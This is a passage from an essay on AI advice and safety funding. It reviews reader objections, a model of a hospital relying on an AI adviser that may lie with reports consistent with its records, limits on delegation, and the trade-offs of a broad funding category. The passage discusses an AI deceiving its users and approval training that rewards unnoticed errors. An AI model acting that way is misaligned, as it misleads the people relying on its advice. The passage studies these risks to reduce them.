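Another reader distrusted any argument against doing something plainly useful on the grounds that other people might respond badly. Dai answered that people could defend work on more powerful AI in the same way. The reader worried instead that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. His main example was training on human approval, which favours mistakes that people don't notice. For harm through advice, this problem is at least as serious as Dai's concern about timing, and it doesn't depend on what leaders decide.

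Working on visible problems can also prepare researchers to work on hidden ones. Dai attributes this reply to Christiano, who defended training on human approval partly because researchers would need the experience to supervise more capable systems later. Dai would ask whether there are even less visible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on.

A sceptic argued that how visible a problem is may be a fairly good guide to how important it is. If people have tried for years to explain how a problem leads to catastrophe and still can't, it probably doesn't. Advocates of research on advice should take this seriously, because the argument that honest mistakes could be existential is still incomplete. The sceptic also suggested leaving philosophical problems to a later AI that accepts correction. That may work for some of them, but asking an unreliable adviser how to make advisers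 reliable would be circular. Dai has some hope that future AI advisers might understand the problems on his list, but he worries about whether they will be good at philosophy.

Some readers thought the idea was already familiar. One found its core in a 2023 talk by Shlegeris. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) had also described a "dangerous valley", where an AI is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society. The paper proposed that regulators be able to block such releases and that outside auditors guard against a false sense of security. These measures would reduce the danger Dai describes without requiring anyone to stop solving visible problems.

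### Using an adviser that may be hostile

People will keep using AI advice while researchers work on these problems, so users also need to know how much influence to give it. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, built an economic model of this choice. In the model, a hospital can't tell whether its AI's goal is to help or to do as much harm as possible, and it can check the AI's claims only against what it already knows.

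In the paper's opening example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without AI, the hospital does best to treat nobody. The hospital then lets an AI see a trait that 40% of patients have, and asks how the trait relates to the need for treatment.

- **Best case:** The patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The hospital treats them and scores 0.4 per patient on average.
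- **Worst case:** The trait is just as informative, but the AI lies. It claims that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two-thirds of the other patients do. Since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the claim matches the hospital's records. The hospital treats the 60% who lack the trait, none of whom benefit, and scores −0.6.

A report can therefore match every figure officials have and still be exactly backwards. If these were the only two possibilities, using the AI's report would be better than ignoring it only if the hospital were more than 60% sure of the best case.

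The hospital can't control what the AI says, but it can limit how many patients the advice affects. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only whether a patient has a trait that 1% of them share. The AI can claim that everyone with the trait needs treatment, but it can't make the hospital treat the other 99%, because the records show that most of them don't need it. The AI can then cause the mistreatment of at most 1% of patients, though it can't help many either.

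When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of a group need treatment, increasing the AI's influence raises both the possible gain and the possible loss at a constant rate. When the share is closer to half, the AI has more opportunity to lie, and the trade-off is worse. As a hospital worries more about the worst case, it should first stop relying on the AI for groups where the right treatment is already fairly clear, and last for groups where about half need treatment.

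The same arithmetic suggests much more caution when harm is permanent. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a hospital deciding whether to treat that 1% of patients should follow the AI's advice only if it is more than 90% sure that the AI is helpful. Ministries considering the bacterium would have to be even more certain. They also couldn't limit the harm by treating only 1% of the farmland, because the bacterium would spread.

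*Friend or Foe* lists some limits of its model in its conclusion: the AI is either completely aligned or completely misaligned, the hospital decides only once, and the true facts are as favourable or as unfavourable as possible. An honest AI that makes mistakes falls between complete alignment and complete misalignment, so the worst case overstates the danger from it. But a cap on influence works against honest errors as well as lies, because it limits the harm even if no one knows which they face.

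*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, handing every kind of decision to an AI is rational only if the AI's values match its user's almost perfectly. Handing over particular kinds of problem can be rational even with a moderate mismatch, if the AI is much more accurate than the user or can do things the user can't. This suggests that a government should decide how far to rely on AI separately for each type of decision, instead of approving one system for everything.

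### What a wider category would cost

Better advice also means more capable AI, which was one objection to Demski's proposal to reduce slop. A reader raised the same objection to getting useful research out of AI. Shlegeris replied that it applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, but he accepted that this doesn't make the objection wrong. He still thought that developing methods to make AI safer for a given level of usefulness was a good bet. A pause in building more powerful AI would largely remove the problem, but work on advice can't bring about a pause by itself.

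The five subjects differ in how much they risk speeding up AI. Teaching an AI to reason more accurately is likely to help with almost any task, including building a more powerful AI. Running a crisis exercise with officials or keeping soil stations open would hardly speed up AI. Coefficient Giving considered this risk for its own programme and judged the net effect more likely to be positive, partly because the grants were fairly small and went to particular uses of AI, not to fundamental improvements. Guest and colleagues suggest that public funders should favour work that reduces large risks more than it increases usefulness, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway. By that standard, tests on decision-makers and independent expertise should come before general improvements in accuracy.

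A wider category could also lose its focus. Almost every AI error is bad advice to someone, so a funder with a heading for advice could easily spend the whole budget on homework helpers and customer service. A funder could reduce this risk by using the questions about checking and reversal, and supporting only work on cases where people can't readily check the answer and can't undo the result. That would include the bacterium case and exclude most of what chatbots get wrong each day.

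A rule this strict might exclude too much. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites WASH-1400, a 1970s US study of nuclear reactor safety. Regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures, but the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk of an accident. Critics disputed its probabilities. Four years after the study, the accident at Three Mile Island began with minor events of the kind it had described. Funders could allow for this by spending a small part of the budget on tracing how ordinary errors spread from one decision to the next.
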